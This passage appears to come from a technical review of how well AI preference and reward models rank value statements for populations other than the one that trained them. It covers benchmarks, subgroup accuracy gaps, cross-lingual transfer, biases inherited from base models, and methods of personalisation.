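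Errors also cancel reliably only in large groups. In a group of five that splits three to two, the model with independent errors predicts the correct majority only about 58% of the time. The systems that draft group statements mostly worked with groups of about this size, so they depended much more on accurate predictions about each member.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) measures the two abilities separately. The researchers calculate a win rate for each policy proposal from people's choices between pairs, then check how closely a sample's win rates match those of all participants. They compare a random sample of 5%, 25% or 50% of the participants with the same sample plus a language model's predictions for other people. The same comparison is a useful check for a preference model, because if a poll of 5% of Brazilians ranks the statements just as accurately without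 the model's predictions, the developer doesn't need them.

To compare whole rankings, researchers use a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose a group ranks five statements A, B, C, D, E and a model ranks them B, A, C, D, E. The rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs, so the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. A model that swaps D and E instead also gets 0.8, even though it correctly ranks the group's favourite first. *Personalized RewardBench* uses a weighted version in which pairs near the top count more. With those weights, swapping A and B gives 0.64 and swapping D and E gives 0.88.

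Even a weighted correlation doesn't measure how much approval the group loses when the model picks the wrong statement. To measure this, the developer can ask people in the group whether they approve of each statement, then subtract the approval for the model's top choice from the approval for the group's favourite. If 82% approve of the favourite, A, and 79% approve of B, choosing B lowers approval by three points. If only 62% approve of B, the same mistake lowers approval by 20 points, but the rank correlation is the same. The approval ratings also show whether the top statement is acceptable at all.

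A small sample will exaggerate the loss, because the statement that looks best often scored highest by chance. If five statements all have 70% approval and a separate set of 50 people rates each one, the highest result will be around 77% on average. A model would then seem to lose about seven points, even though all five statements are equally popular. To avoid this, the developer can use half the raters to identify the group's favourite and the other half to measure approval.

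The group's own ranking may be unreliable too. In the speech study, the researchers split each pair's 15 listeners into random halves, and for commercial speech systems the two majorities agreed only 53% of the time. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of meaning, shows how to calculate the limit that unreliable ratings place on a model's correlation with the group's average. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, the average of n ratings has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), and a perfect model's correlation with that average is the square root of that reliability. With r = 0.2 and ten raters, the reliability is 0.71 and the limit is about 0.85. With thirty raters, the limit rises to 0.94.

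### What the existing benchmarks test

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. The best-known benchmarks don't sample populations, and most of their questions have answers that people in any country should agree on.

Lambert and colleagues built most of RewardBench from pairs in which one reply is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other reply's code, and they expect a good model to be right every time. The best model in their 2024 results scored 89.0% overall and 97.3% on reasoning, but 74.3% on a section taken from older sets of human choices. Malik and colleagues made RewardBench's successor harder by asking models to find the one correct reply among four, so guessing scores 25%. The top score in their 2025 results was 84.1%. They deliberately avoided human preferences as the standard because those are subjective. That makes sense for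 testing factual accuracy, but it means the benchmark can't be used to compare populations.

The title of *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes it as a test of generalisation "across diverse preferences". For each of 1,097 instances, language models wrote four replies in different styles and then, for each reply, a prompt that made it the best choice. The model being tested has to match the reply to the need expressed in the prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop.

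Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, and the best rate of picking the right reply out of four was 49.27%. The model with the best four-reply result was a large chatbot that ranked all four at once. It gave the same full ranking for three wordings of a prompt only 16.34% of the time, compared with 57.95% for the model with the best pairwise accuracy. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's pairwise accuracy will carry over to choosing among many drafts.

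These warnings are useful, but they concern whether a model can follow a need stated in the prompt. People inspected a fifth of the instances, but nobody chose between the replies. The whole benchmark is in English, and Zhou and Li say that it omits cultural context and user background, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to predict what Brazilians prefer.

*Personalized RewardBench* draws more on real people. Each of its 2,830 pairs is based on a different user's question and a list of what that user needed from the answer. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one reply that met those needs and one designed not to. The users never compared the replies, so these preferences are also constructed.

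Gemini 3 Flash itself achieved the best score, 75.94%, on lifestyle questions. In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so they could succeed only when the user's needs matched what people generally want. The replies in each pair also differed slightly in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred replies an average of about 4.9 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the others 4.3 to 4.6. This gap may explain some of the models' success.

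Gemini 3 Flash was between 97.78% and 99.09% accurate when given the list of needs. This shows that the constructed answers are consistent with the lists. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound, but it is not a noise ceiling because it doesn't measure how consistently users would choose between the replies.

| Benchmark | What makes a reply the right choice | Does it sample populations? | Best reported score | Score from guessing |
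|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) | Mostly checkable quality; older human choices in one section | No | 89.0% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | Mostly correctness or following instructions | No | 84.1% | 25% on most questions |
| RMGAP (Zhou and Li) | Fit with a need written into the prompt | No | 69.97% in pairs, 49.27% among four | 50% and 25% |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Fit with a list of one user's needs | No; real users' questions, constructed preferences | 75.94% | 50% |

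## How well do existing models rank statements for other populations?

Much of the published evidence on this question comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Researchers have compared the accuracy of trained models across groups of users, and they have changed the topic, the sample or the language. A developer who uses a British preference model in Brazil changes several of these at once.

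### New topics in the same country

Bakker and colleagues kept 302 questions on 14 topics out of training. To choose them, they first deleted phrases such as "should the government" from all their questions so that the software would group the questions by subject rather than by stock wording. They then clustered the questions and moved randomly chosen clusters into a test set until it held at least 300 questions. They made 1,000 such splits and kept the one in which the test topics were about as varied as the training topics.

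The researchers repeated the comparison with human writing on these topics, using 186 new people. The win rate based on average ratings barely changed, at 76%, but the rate based on each person's favourite statement and favourite opinion fell from 65% to 59.5%. Bakker and colleagues describe the rates on new and familiar topics as similar, with no apparent loss of performance. However, judging by the 95% intervals (61% to 69% on familiar topics, 56% to 63% on new ones), the 5.5-point drop is about twice its standard error, so a small loss on new topics seems more likely than none.

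The new topics also divided people less. At least one member took the opposite side from the rest of the group in 50.6% of rounds on familiar topics, compared with 37.1% on new topics. Group size may explain part of this difference, because the main test used groups of five on familiar topics and groups of four on new ones. If 87% of people took the majority side on every question, about 50% of groups of five would contain a dissenter, but only 43% of groups of four. The smaller share of divisive questions doesn't explain the drop in win rate. On familiar topics, the system's best statement beat the best opinion 66% of the time on divisive questions and 63% of the time on the others, so having fewer divisive questions would lower the overall rate by less than half a percentage point.

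These win rates describe the whole system. To see what the preference model contributed on new topics, the researchers had 267 people compare the full system with a version without the ranking step. Ranking raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 30% on new topics and 13% on familiar ones. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, but the preference model doesn't seem to have helped less on new topics.

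The test involved no new population, and the researchers removed questions about what other countries should do. Their starting questions include whether to abandon HS2 (a British railway project), whether to cut the BBC's subsidy and whether the monarch should be able to issue pardons. Someone repeating the test in Brazil would have to replace many of these questions, which would change the topic along with the population. A fair comparison would use only questions that make sense in both countries, such as whether to tax unhealthy food.

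### A representative sample

Tessler and colleagues also tested the Habermas Machine on new topics and report that its results held. These tests were part of a set of experiments with 1,692 people in 349 groups. Like Bakker and colleagues, they recruited most participants through a crowdsourcing site, where people choose to sign up. For a virtual citizens' assembly, they used the Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery. The foundation drew people from each demographic group so that the assembly would resemble the adult population of the United Kingdom.

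The researchers report that their main findings held in the assembly, including the finding that groups were less divided at the end of the process than at the start. They measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores zero.

The result makes it more likely that a system developed mainly with crowdworkers will work for the wider British public. It is weaker evidence about the preference model, because the members' own votes could correct some of the model's mistakes, and good drafting or the critiques can also reduce division.

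Overall accuracy on a representative sample can also obscure a group for whom the model is much less accurate. In an invented example, a model ranks 74% of pairs correctly for people under 55 and 64% for older people. If older people make up 15% of the crowdworkers, the model's overall accuracy is 72.5%. In a representative sample where they make up 35%, it is 70.5%. A developer who saw only that two-point drop might conclude that the model works for everyone, even though it is ten points less accurate for 35% of the population.

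### Accuracy for different groups of PRISM users

PRISM lets researchers study groups separately. Its participants came from 75 countries and answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that the survey answers varied most with religion, location and ethnicity. Black and African participants, for example, tended to put more weight on creativity, diversity and personalisation.

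Li and colleagues then tested nine public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the same users. The models' developers don't list PRISM as training data, so the models probably weren't trained on data from its users. The researchers measured pairwise accuracy for each group, then calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy for each personal attribute.

| Attribute | Gap between best-served and worst-served group, across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference at the 5% level | People in the smallest group |
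|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 | 43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally unfair across groups and that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. They suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but concede that differences in training data might explain this. The largest model only partly fits that pattern, since it had one of the smallest gaps for age (1.0 points) but the largest of all for religion (16.1 points).

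The measured gaps between religious groups are probably much too large. PRISM has 711 non-religious users and 458 Christians, but only 10 Buddhists, 6 followers of folk religions, 5 Hindus and 3 Sikhs. The best and worst results will often come from these tiny groups, where one unusual person can change the figure. Suppose a model is right about 65% of pairs in every religious group, and each PRISM interaction supplies one independent pair. Sampling error alone would then produce an average gap of about 11 points between the best and worst of the ten groups, which is larger than the gap measured for five of the nine models. Some interactions supply several pairs, which would lower this figure, but a model's errors on pairs from the same person tend to be correlated, which would raise it.

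The gaps between regions are better supported, because even the smallest region has 43 people. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.4 points, and eight of the nine models had gaps above 5 points. However, the significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat every pair as independent. If pairs from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, chance alone would produce a gap of 5 or 6 points.

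A real gap in accuracy could also have causes other than a difference in values. PRISM's users wrote their own prompts, so each group judged different replies, and some groups may have faced closer choices. Ties can also affect accuracy, because the researchers' formula counts a tie as a preference for the second reply, and the model has to guess which reply came second. If a model guesses correctly on half the ties and ranks 70% of the other pairs correctly, its measured accuracy will be 68% for a group that ties on a tenth of its pairs and 66% for a group that ties on a fifth.

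To attribute the gaps to missing training ratings, the researchers would have needed a noise ceiling for each group and a model trained on that group's own ratings. PRISM records who gave each score, so it could be used for a proper test that leaves one region out of the training data, but most regions have too few people. By the earlier calculation, detecting a five-point drop requires 160 to 220 people per population. The United States (302 people), the United Kingdom (271) and the rest of Europe (292) have enough, but Africa (114), Asia (57) and the Middle East (43) do not.

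### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle also used PRISM, along with OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The study compares a model's scores for the possible answers with the share of people who chose each answer. It covers seven public reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, Ultra and three from the OpenAssistant project. Elle ran most of the tests in 2024, so all seven models are old now.

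Suppose a question has three possible answers, "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and the model scores them 1, 0 and 0. Elle takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, which turns the scores into shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. These can be compared with a group in which, say, 70% agreed, 10% were neutral and 20% disagreed. The next step is to work out how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to match the group's. Elle then calculates

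$$\text{alignment} = \text{average over all questions of } \left(1 - \frac{\text{distance between the two distributions}}{\text{largest possible distance}}\right)$$

In this example, the distance is 0.136 steps out of a possible 2, so the alignment on this question is 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. For PRISM, where the answers have no natural order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance in the same formula instead.

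When Elle compared the models with all PRISM respondents as a single group, OpenAssistant's 7-billion-parameter model had the best alignment, at 0.930, and Beaver had the worst, at 0.732. The choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of demographic group did.

A model can have high alignment and still rank the answers in the wrong order, so an alignment of 0.930 does not mean 93% accuracy. If 55% of people choose answer a and 45% choose b, a model whose scores imply 48% and 52% ranks b first but still gets 0.93 on the version of the measure for ordered answers. A model whose scores imply 90% and 10% gets only 0.65, although it ranks the answers correctly. Multiplying all of a model's scores by five would change its alignment without changing any ranking, so some of the difference in alignment between Beaver and the OpenAssistant model may come from how spread out their scores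 are.

Elle puts more weight on which groups a model matches best, and the seven models were similar in this respect. Elle ranked the groups by how well each model aligned with them on OpinionQA, and the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and lower for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Overall, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. If one model matches a group badly, a developer therefore cannot count on another model to do better.

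For US citizenship, the correlation was only 0.05. If that category contains just two groups, citizens and non-citizens, any two models either agree completely (1) or disagree completely (−1). The average across pairs of models is 0.05 when five models match one group better and two match the other, which could easily happen by chance.

The study doesn't train a model on one group and test it on another. It also has no group that the models are known to have learned from, so low alignment doesn't show a failure to generalise. The OpinionQA respondents all come from American surveys, and a model that ranks groups of Americans one way may treat groups of Brazilians quite differently.

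### Telling the model who is judging

If a pooled model matches a group badly, the easiest remedy would be to describe the group in the model's input. Elle tried this in three ways. The first added a short self-description, such as a statement that the person was born female. The second told the model to answer as if it had that characteristic. The third added a survey question about the characteristic, followed by the answer. The tests covered 12 characteristics and 180 groups.

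None of the three worked reliably. On OpinionQA, most models matched a group's answers better without the description than with it. The changes were statistically significant but very small, with effect sizes from 0.064 to 0.148.

Elle also tested whether the descriptions made the models less likely to prefer stereotypes, using StereoSet, a dataset that pairs each context with a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. Two of the five models tested, Beaver and LLM-Blender, preferred the stereotyped sentence more often when given a description. OpenAssistant's smallest type of model, built on the DeBERTa network, preferred it less often, and the other two barely changed, so a developer can't tell in advance which effect a description will have.

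These results don't count against personal preference models like the one Bakker and colleagues built, which learned from thousands of examples linking a person's written opinion to that person's ratings. Elle added descriptions of the judge to models that had presumably never seen such descriptions linked to the judge's choices, so there is little reason to expect the models to use them well.

### Different ratings and different rankings

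Two groups can give very different ratings and still rank the same texts in the same order. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies from a shared pool of 1,761 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These figures come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they presumably describe the odds of a higher rating. The regression also included country, but the significant effects the researchers list all concern gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

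If men rate every reply one point less toxic than women do, both groups rank the replies in the same order, so a preference model trained on women's choices would be just as accurate for men. A cut-off based on women's ratings would suit men less well. If the developer blocks every reply that women rate 4 or higher for toxicity, some of the blocked replies would be ones that men rate only 3. The study therefore gives a developer more reason to worry about deciding which texts are acceptable than about ranking them.

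A person's group was also a fairly weak predictor of how they would rate a reply. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the six groups they used for training.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 points less toxic than models trained on men's.

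So the choice of raters does affect the trained models, though only by a few points here. The experiment is close to a test across populations, but the groups never rated one another's models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs instead. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it may not agree equally well with each group. Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness than White participants, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. Black readers might have scored those models differently.

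### Changing only the language

In Brazil, the British preference model would have to process Portuguese. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, studied the effect of language by keeping the preferences fixed. They collected 86,000 English comparisons from five public datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from two small multilingual language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. To test the reward models, they translated RewardBench.

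| Test language | Llama trained on that language | Llama trained on English | Qwen trained on that language | Qwen trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The models trained on English did better in every language. The researchers conclude that developers can use English preference data for other languages without paying to translate it.

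The averages for Chinese are misleading because they include a reasoning section, which covers mathematics and programming. The English-trained Llama model was 26.7 points better than the Chinese-trained model on that section but 14 points worse on ordinary chat. Averaged over the three other sections, it was about 3 points worse, and the Qwen version was about 2 points worse. A developer ranking statements about how an AI system should behave would care more about those three sections than about the reasoning section.

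The "Korean" model learned from translations of the English comparisons, and the correct answers in the Korean test come from the English benchmark. No Korean raters were involved, so the experiment does not involve a new population. It does show that a model can still recognise a preference after translation.

It also gives some idea of how much accuracy a model can lose through language alone. Hong and colleagues tested ArmoRM, one of the nine models in the audit by Li and colleagues, on the same pairs in all five languages. Its accuracy was 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. GPT-4o fell from 86.7% in English to 72.1% in Chinese. If the British model does badly in Brazil, it may be partly because it handles Portuguese less well than English. The developer can check this by translating the British test statements into Portuguese and measuring how well the model still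 predicts the British ratings. Any further drop with Brazilian raters would need another explanation.

### Statements about politics and values

None of these experiments trains a preference model on one population's ratings and measures its pairwise accuracy on another's, and none uses value statements written for an AI system. Two further tests by Li and colleagues, which use short texts about public issues, come closest.

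In one test, GPT-4o was asked to answer controversial questions, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, in at most 50 words and as a member of a particular group would. A reward model then scored the answers. Answers from a non-religious point of view averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for Muslim and −7.2 for Buddhist points of view. Answers written as if by someone in the United States averaged −5.3, compared with −6.1 for someone in Latin America or the Caribbean.

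Li and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards some groups' perspectives. That may be right, but GPT-4o wrote all the answers and may have made the Buddhist ones vaguer or more stereotyped. A lower average also doesn't mean that the model ranks statements wrongly for Buddhists, because it could give every Buddhist answer a low score and still put those answers in the order Buddhists would choose.

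The other test used CIVICS, a dataset of real statements by governments and other organisations on subjects such as disability rights. The average score was 2.24 for Italian statements, 1.83 for German ones and 1.68 for French ones, but only 0.70 for Canadian and 0.65 for Australian ones. The researchers take this as confirmation that reward models have geographic preferences. However, the Canadian statements' second-lowest score is not very consistent with the GPT-4o test, in which answers written as if by North Americans were among the highest-scoring.

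The statements also differ in content. One French statement declares the inclusion of disabled people a priority of the presidential term. One Australian statement says that helping disabled people keep their tenancies can make them more independent. A model might score the French statement higher because it sounds more like a promise, whatever country it came from. CIVICS can't show whether either score is a mistake, because its annotators labelled the values each statement expresses, such as equality or support, and didn't record whether they agreed with it.

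## Why do rankings fail to carry over, and what reduces the error?

When a preference model trained on British ratings ranks statements badly in Brazil, the remedy depends on the cause. Brazil may have the same kinds of people in different proportions, in which case a developer can correct the error using the British ratings. But if the same kind of person wants something different in Brazil, the developer can't learn that from the British ratings. Errors can also come from the language model on which the preference model is built, or from how training handles disagreement.

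### A different mix of people

Suppose 60% of the raters prefer statement A to statement B. A pooled preference model ranks A first and is correct for 60% of them. In a population where only 30% prefer A, the same model still ranks A first, so its accuracy falls to 30%.

The developer can correct this by weighting the old ratings. Each group's weight is its share of the new population divided by its share of the raters, so people who prefer A get a weight of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and people who prefer B get 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. A model trained on the weighted ratings ranks B first, which matches the preference of 70% of the new population. A pooled model can't do better, because at least 30% of people disagree with either order. A personal model that is given each person's group can predict everyone's preference correctly, provided nobody records a choice by mistake.

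Barreto and colleagues compare this to a game in which a player picks one of two texts and wins if the judge prefers it. If p is the chance that a given judge prefers the first text, the best possible win rates are

$$\text{picking before the judge is known: } \max(E[p],\, 1-E[p]) \qquad \text{picking afterwards: } E[\max(p,\, 1-p)]$$

where E is the average over all judges. The second rate is never lower than the first. In the example, they are 70% and 100%.

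Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few people's ratings count for a lot. By a standard formula, 1,000 raters weighted as above give an estimate about as precise as 730 unweighted raters would. If a group makes up 2% of the raters but half of the new population, the equivalent number falls to about 78. Weighting can't correct for a group that has no raters at all.

The developer also needs to know which groups matter and how large they are in the new population. A census gives people's ages and religions, but these may have little to do with what they prefer. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) sorted raters into groups by the values that best explained their ratings. For American opinion surveys, the groups largely matched political ideology. For the toxicity of chatbot conversations, the groups differed mainly in their tolerance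 for offensive language and had nearly the same demographic make-up. Weighting the toxicity raters by age or ethnicity would therefore barely change the share of tolerant people.

### The same trait, a different preference

Weighting assumes that people of the same kind want the same things everywhere. If they don't, it can make the ranking worse.

In an invented example, 40% of the British raters are religious. One statement says an AI system should draw on a grieving user's faith, and another says it should give only secular advice. The first appeals to 80% of religious raters and 30% of the others, so the raters split evenly. In Brazil, 80% of people are religious, but only 40% of religious Brazilians prefer the first statement, perhaps because they would rather hear about faith from a priest than from a chatbot. If 30% of other Brazilians also prefer it, its true support is 38%. Weighting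 the British ratings to match Brazil's share of religious people raises the predicted support from 50% to 70%, so the weighted prediction confidently favors the wrong statement.

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the mix of people, and concept shift is a change in the link between their traits and their preferences. The British ratings contain no information about what religious Brazilians want, so the developer needs new ratings to find out.

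A small sample can reveal a large change. If the British link held in Brazil, about 40 of 50 religious Brazilians would prefer the first statement, give or take three. In this example, only about 20 would. Repairing the model takes more ratings than detecting the change, because the link may have changed for some topics but not others. The developer can continue training the British model on Brazilian ratings, which should take fewer ratings than training a new model.

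A personal model that relies on traits can fail in the same way. Using the new person's own past choices is safer, because those are already ratings from the new population.

### Values inherited from the language model

A preference model starts out as a language model and keeps some of its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The words included 263 that psychologists had classified as related to agency (such as "success" and "freedom") or communion (such as "love" and "family").

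When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) was 0.40 to 0.43 for these differences. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random rank from the family that ranked a group of words higher would be higher than a random rank from the other family about 61% of the time.

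The gap also appears among the highest-scoring answers. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. The preference data can't fully explain this, because the top answers also differed between a Gemma and a Llama model that one developer had trained on the same data. They were variations of "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model.

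To see whether the difference existed before preference training, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to each word. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, they calculate

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Log differences alone would overweight words that neither model would ever use. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger log difference (6.9) than a word that rises from 2% to 30% (2.7). Multiplying each log difference by the word's average probability gives the first word a score of almost zero and the second a score of 0.43. By this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

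The researchers then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical settings. In one pair, trained on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that many did not close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen.

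Bakker and colleagues trained their preference model on 10,434 pairs, fewer than the smallest set in these experiments. The comparison is rough because their language model was much larger and their task much narrower. But a developer with a similar number of pairs shouldn't assume that training on the ratings has replaced the language model's original values. Those values probably have the most influence on subjects that the raters never judged, which are also the subjects most likely to be new in another country.

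More ratings help, and so does choosing the base model with its values in mind. A developer could also train on two different bases and ask people about the statements the resulting models rank differently, but this would miss any leaning the bases share. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models from several developers and found that all tended to prefer answers that gave God little importance and showed little national pride.

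### Disagreement treated as noise

Most preference datasets record one person's choice for each pair. The record can be the same whether 51% of people or everyone would choose a over b, and training pushes the scores apart in both cases.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to correct this without collecting more human ratings. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If k of the n judgments favour the first text, the margin is

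$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A split of ten to nil gives a margin of 1, eight to two gives 0.6 and five to five gives 0. The penalty for each pair then becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. When the chosen text is already 1 point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 for an evenly contested pair and 0.69 for a unanimous one. Training therefore has more reason to keep widening the gap on unanimous pairs than on contested ones.

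The researchers tested this on 150 pairs of texts, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each text. On the two datasets not used for training, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.377 to 0.488. On the four used for training, it rose only from 0.734 to 0.749.

The improvement on new data is promising but uncertain. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.488 runs from about 0.24 to 0.67. Most of the gain came from PRISM, while the average error on the other new dataset, UltraFeedback, rose slightly. The test also measures agreement with three people's guesses about what others would prefer, so it doesn't involve a new population.

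Asking one language model the same question ten times shows how uncertain that model is, which may have little to do with how divided Brazilians are. If Llama picks the secular advice every time, training will treat the preference as unanimous. Padmakumar and colleagues say that several human judgments of each pair would be ideal, but that collecting them for existing datasets would cost too much. A developer could buy several human judgments per pair for a small sample in the new population and use them to check the synthetic ones.

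### Does it help to know who someone is?

A personal model needs information about each new person, and demographic details are the easiest to collect. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, different facts about PRISM users and asked it to predict which replies they preferred.

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| Person's description of their values | 63.22% |
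| Demographic details, such as age, religion and location | 63.34% |
| Weights the person gave to qualities such as factuality | 63.63% |
| A persona that the model wrote first | 64.02% |
| Person's instructions for how a chatbot should behave | 64.24% |
| Persona, weights and instructions together | 66.17% |

Demographic details added less than a percentage point. That gain could be chance, because the figures are averages of five runs on 15% of the data, and the standard errors elsewhere in the paper are mostly 0.5 to 0.9 points for PRISM. Combining persona, weights and instructions did better, but that requires people to say much more about what they want.

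More evidence suggests that demographics add little. Elle's attempts to describe the judge to existing reward models mostly failed. Sorensen and colleagues trained models to use demographic details, but the details usually gave only a small, statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was a set of American opinion surveys, where the details included political affiliation.

### Written value profiles

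Sorensen and colleagues' alternative is a value profile, a short text describing the values that seem to explain a person's ratings. For example, a profile might say that someone has a high tolerance for offensive language. One language model reads some of the person's ratings and writes the profile. A second model, trained on other people's profiles and ratings, then uses the profile to predict how the person will rate something new.

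To measure how useful a profile is, the researchers calculated how much it reduced the penalty on new ratings. Suppose the average penalty is 1.00 when the model knows nothing about the person, 0.80 when it sees their ratings directly and 0.85 when it sees only the profile. The profile then preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the useful information. With profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the actual share was over 70% on all four large datasets. (One of these, ValuePrism, has no human raters in the usual sense, because the researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as if it were a person.)

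The raw ratings therefore predict better, but people can read a profile and correct it. Profiles predict better than demographic details on every dataset that includes such details, except the opinion surveys. Sorting the toxicity raters into two groups by profile predicted their ratings better than sorting them by country.

The researchers trained on half the raters and tested on the other half, so the test included new people but no new populations. The profiles were also in English, so they may lose information about values that are hard to express in that language, and the model may interpret a phrase such as "respects authority" differently from the Brazilian it describes.

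### Learning from a person's choices

Several methods skip the written description and learn directly from choices. For a new person, Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model fits only the weights of features it has already learned. This is an ordinary logistic regression on the person's choices, so it needs little data. The researchers tested it with 10 to 90 choices.

In one test, simulated users' preferences depended on four simple properties of a text, such as its length and number of adjectives. The adapted model predicted 80% to 90% of new users' choices. In another test, eight public reward models took the place of people. The researchers trained on seven and adapted to the eighth, using only pairs on which at least three of the eight disagreed with the majority. With enough choices, the adapted model did as well as a pooled one or significantly better. Neither test included real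 people, although the eight reward models had learned from human choices.

The method can only combine features it has already learned. Portuguese speakers may care whether a chatbot addresses an older person as "você" or the more respectful "o senhor". A model trained on English texts probably has no feature for this, and collecting more choices from the new person won't add one. The developer would have to retrain the features with Brazilian ratings.

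In-context adaptation instead adds the person's past choices to the model's input without changing the model. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that the choices alone aren't enough. They analyse a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that averages a person's choices and then applies a fixed linear rule to estimate what that person values.

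The average doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of a preference. If a text with some quality scores 1 point higher for one person and 4 points higher for another, the first will choose it 73% of the time and the second 98%. The share of choices for it minus the share against is 0.46 for the first person and 0.96 for the second. A rule based on this difference that gives the first person the correct weight of 1 gives the second a weight of about 2.1 instead of 4.

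This error can reverse a ranking. Suppose the second person also gives a weight of 1 to each of three other qualities. They should prefer a text with only the first quality to a text with the other three, by 4 points to 3. If each of their past choices involved only one quality, the model estimates 2.1 points to 3 and gets the order wrong, no matter how many choices it learns from.

Sun and colleagues' result is too narrow to support their conclusion that adapting to new people from binary choices is "fundamentally impossible". The problem is the fixed linear rule, which a different method of estimation can avoid. The rates of 73% and 98% are enough to recover the weights of 1 and 4, and Barreto and colleagues' logistic regression would do so given enough choices.

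Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their model, the strength of a preference is half the average choice divided by the average response time, with choices coded as +1 and −1. The two people in the example would have average response times of 0.23 and 0.12 in the model's units, which gives the correct strengths of 1 and 4.

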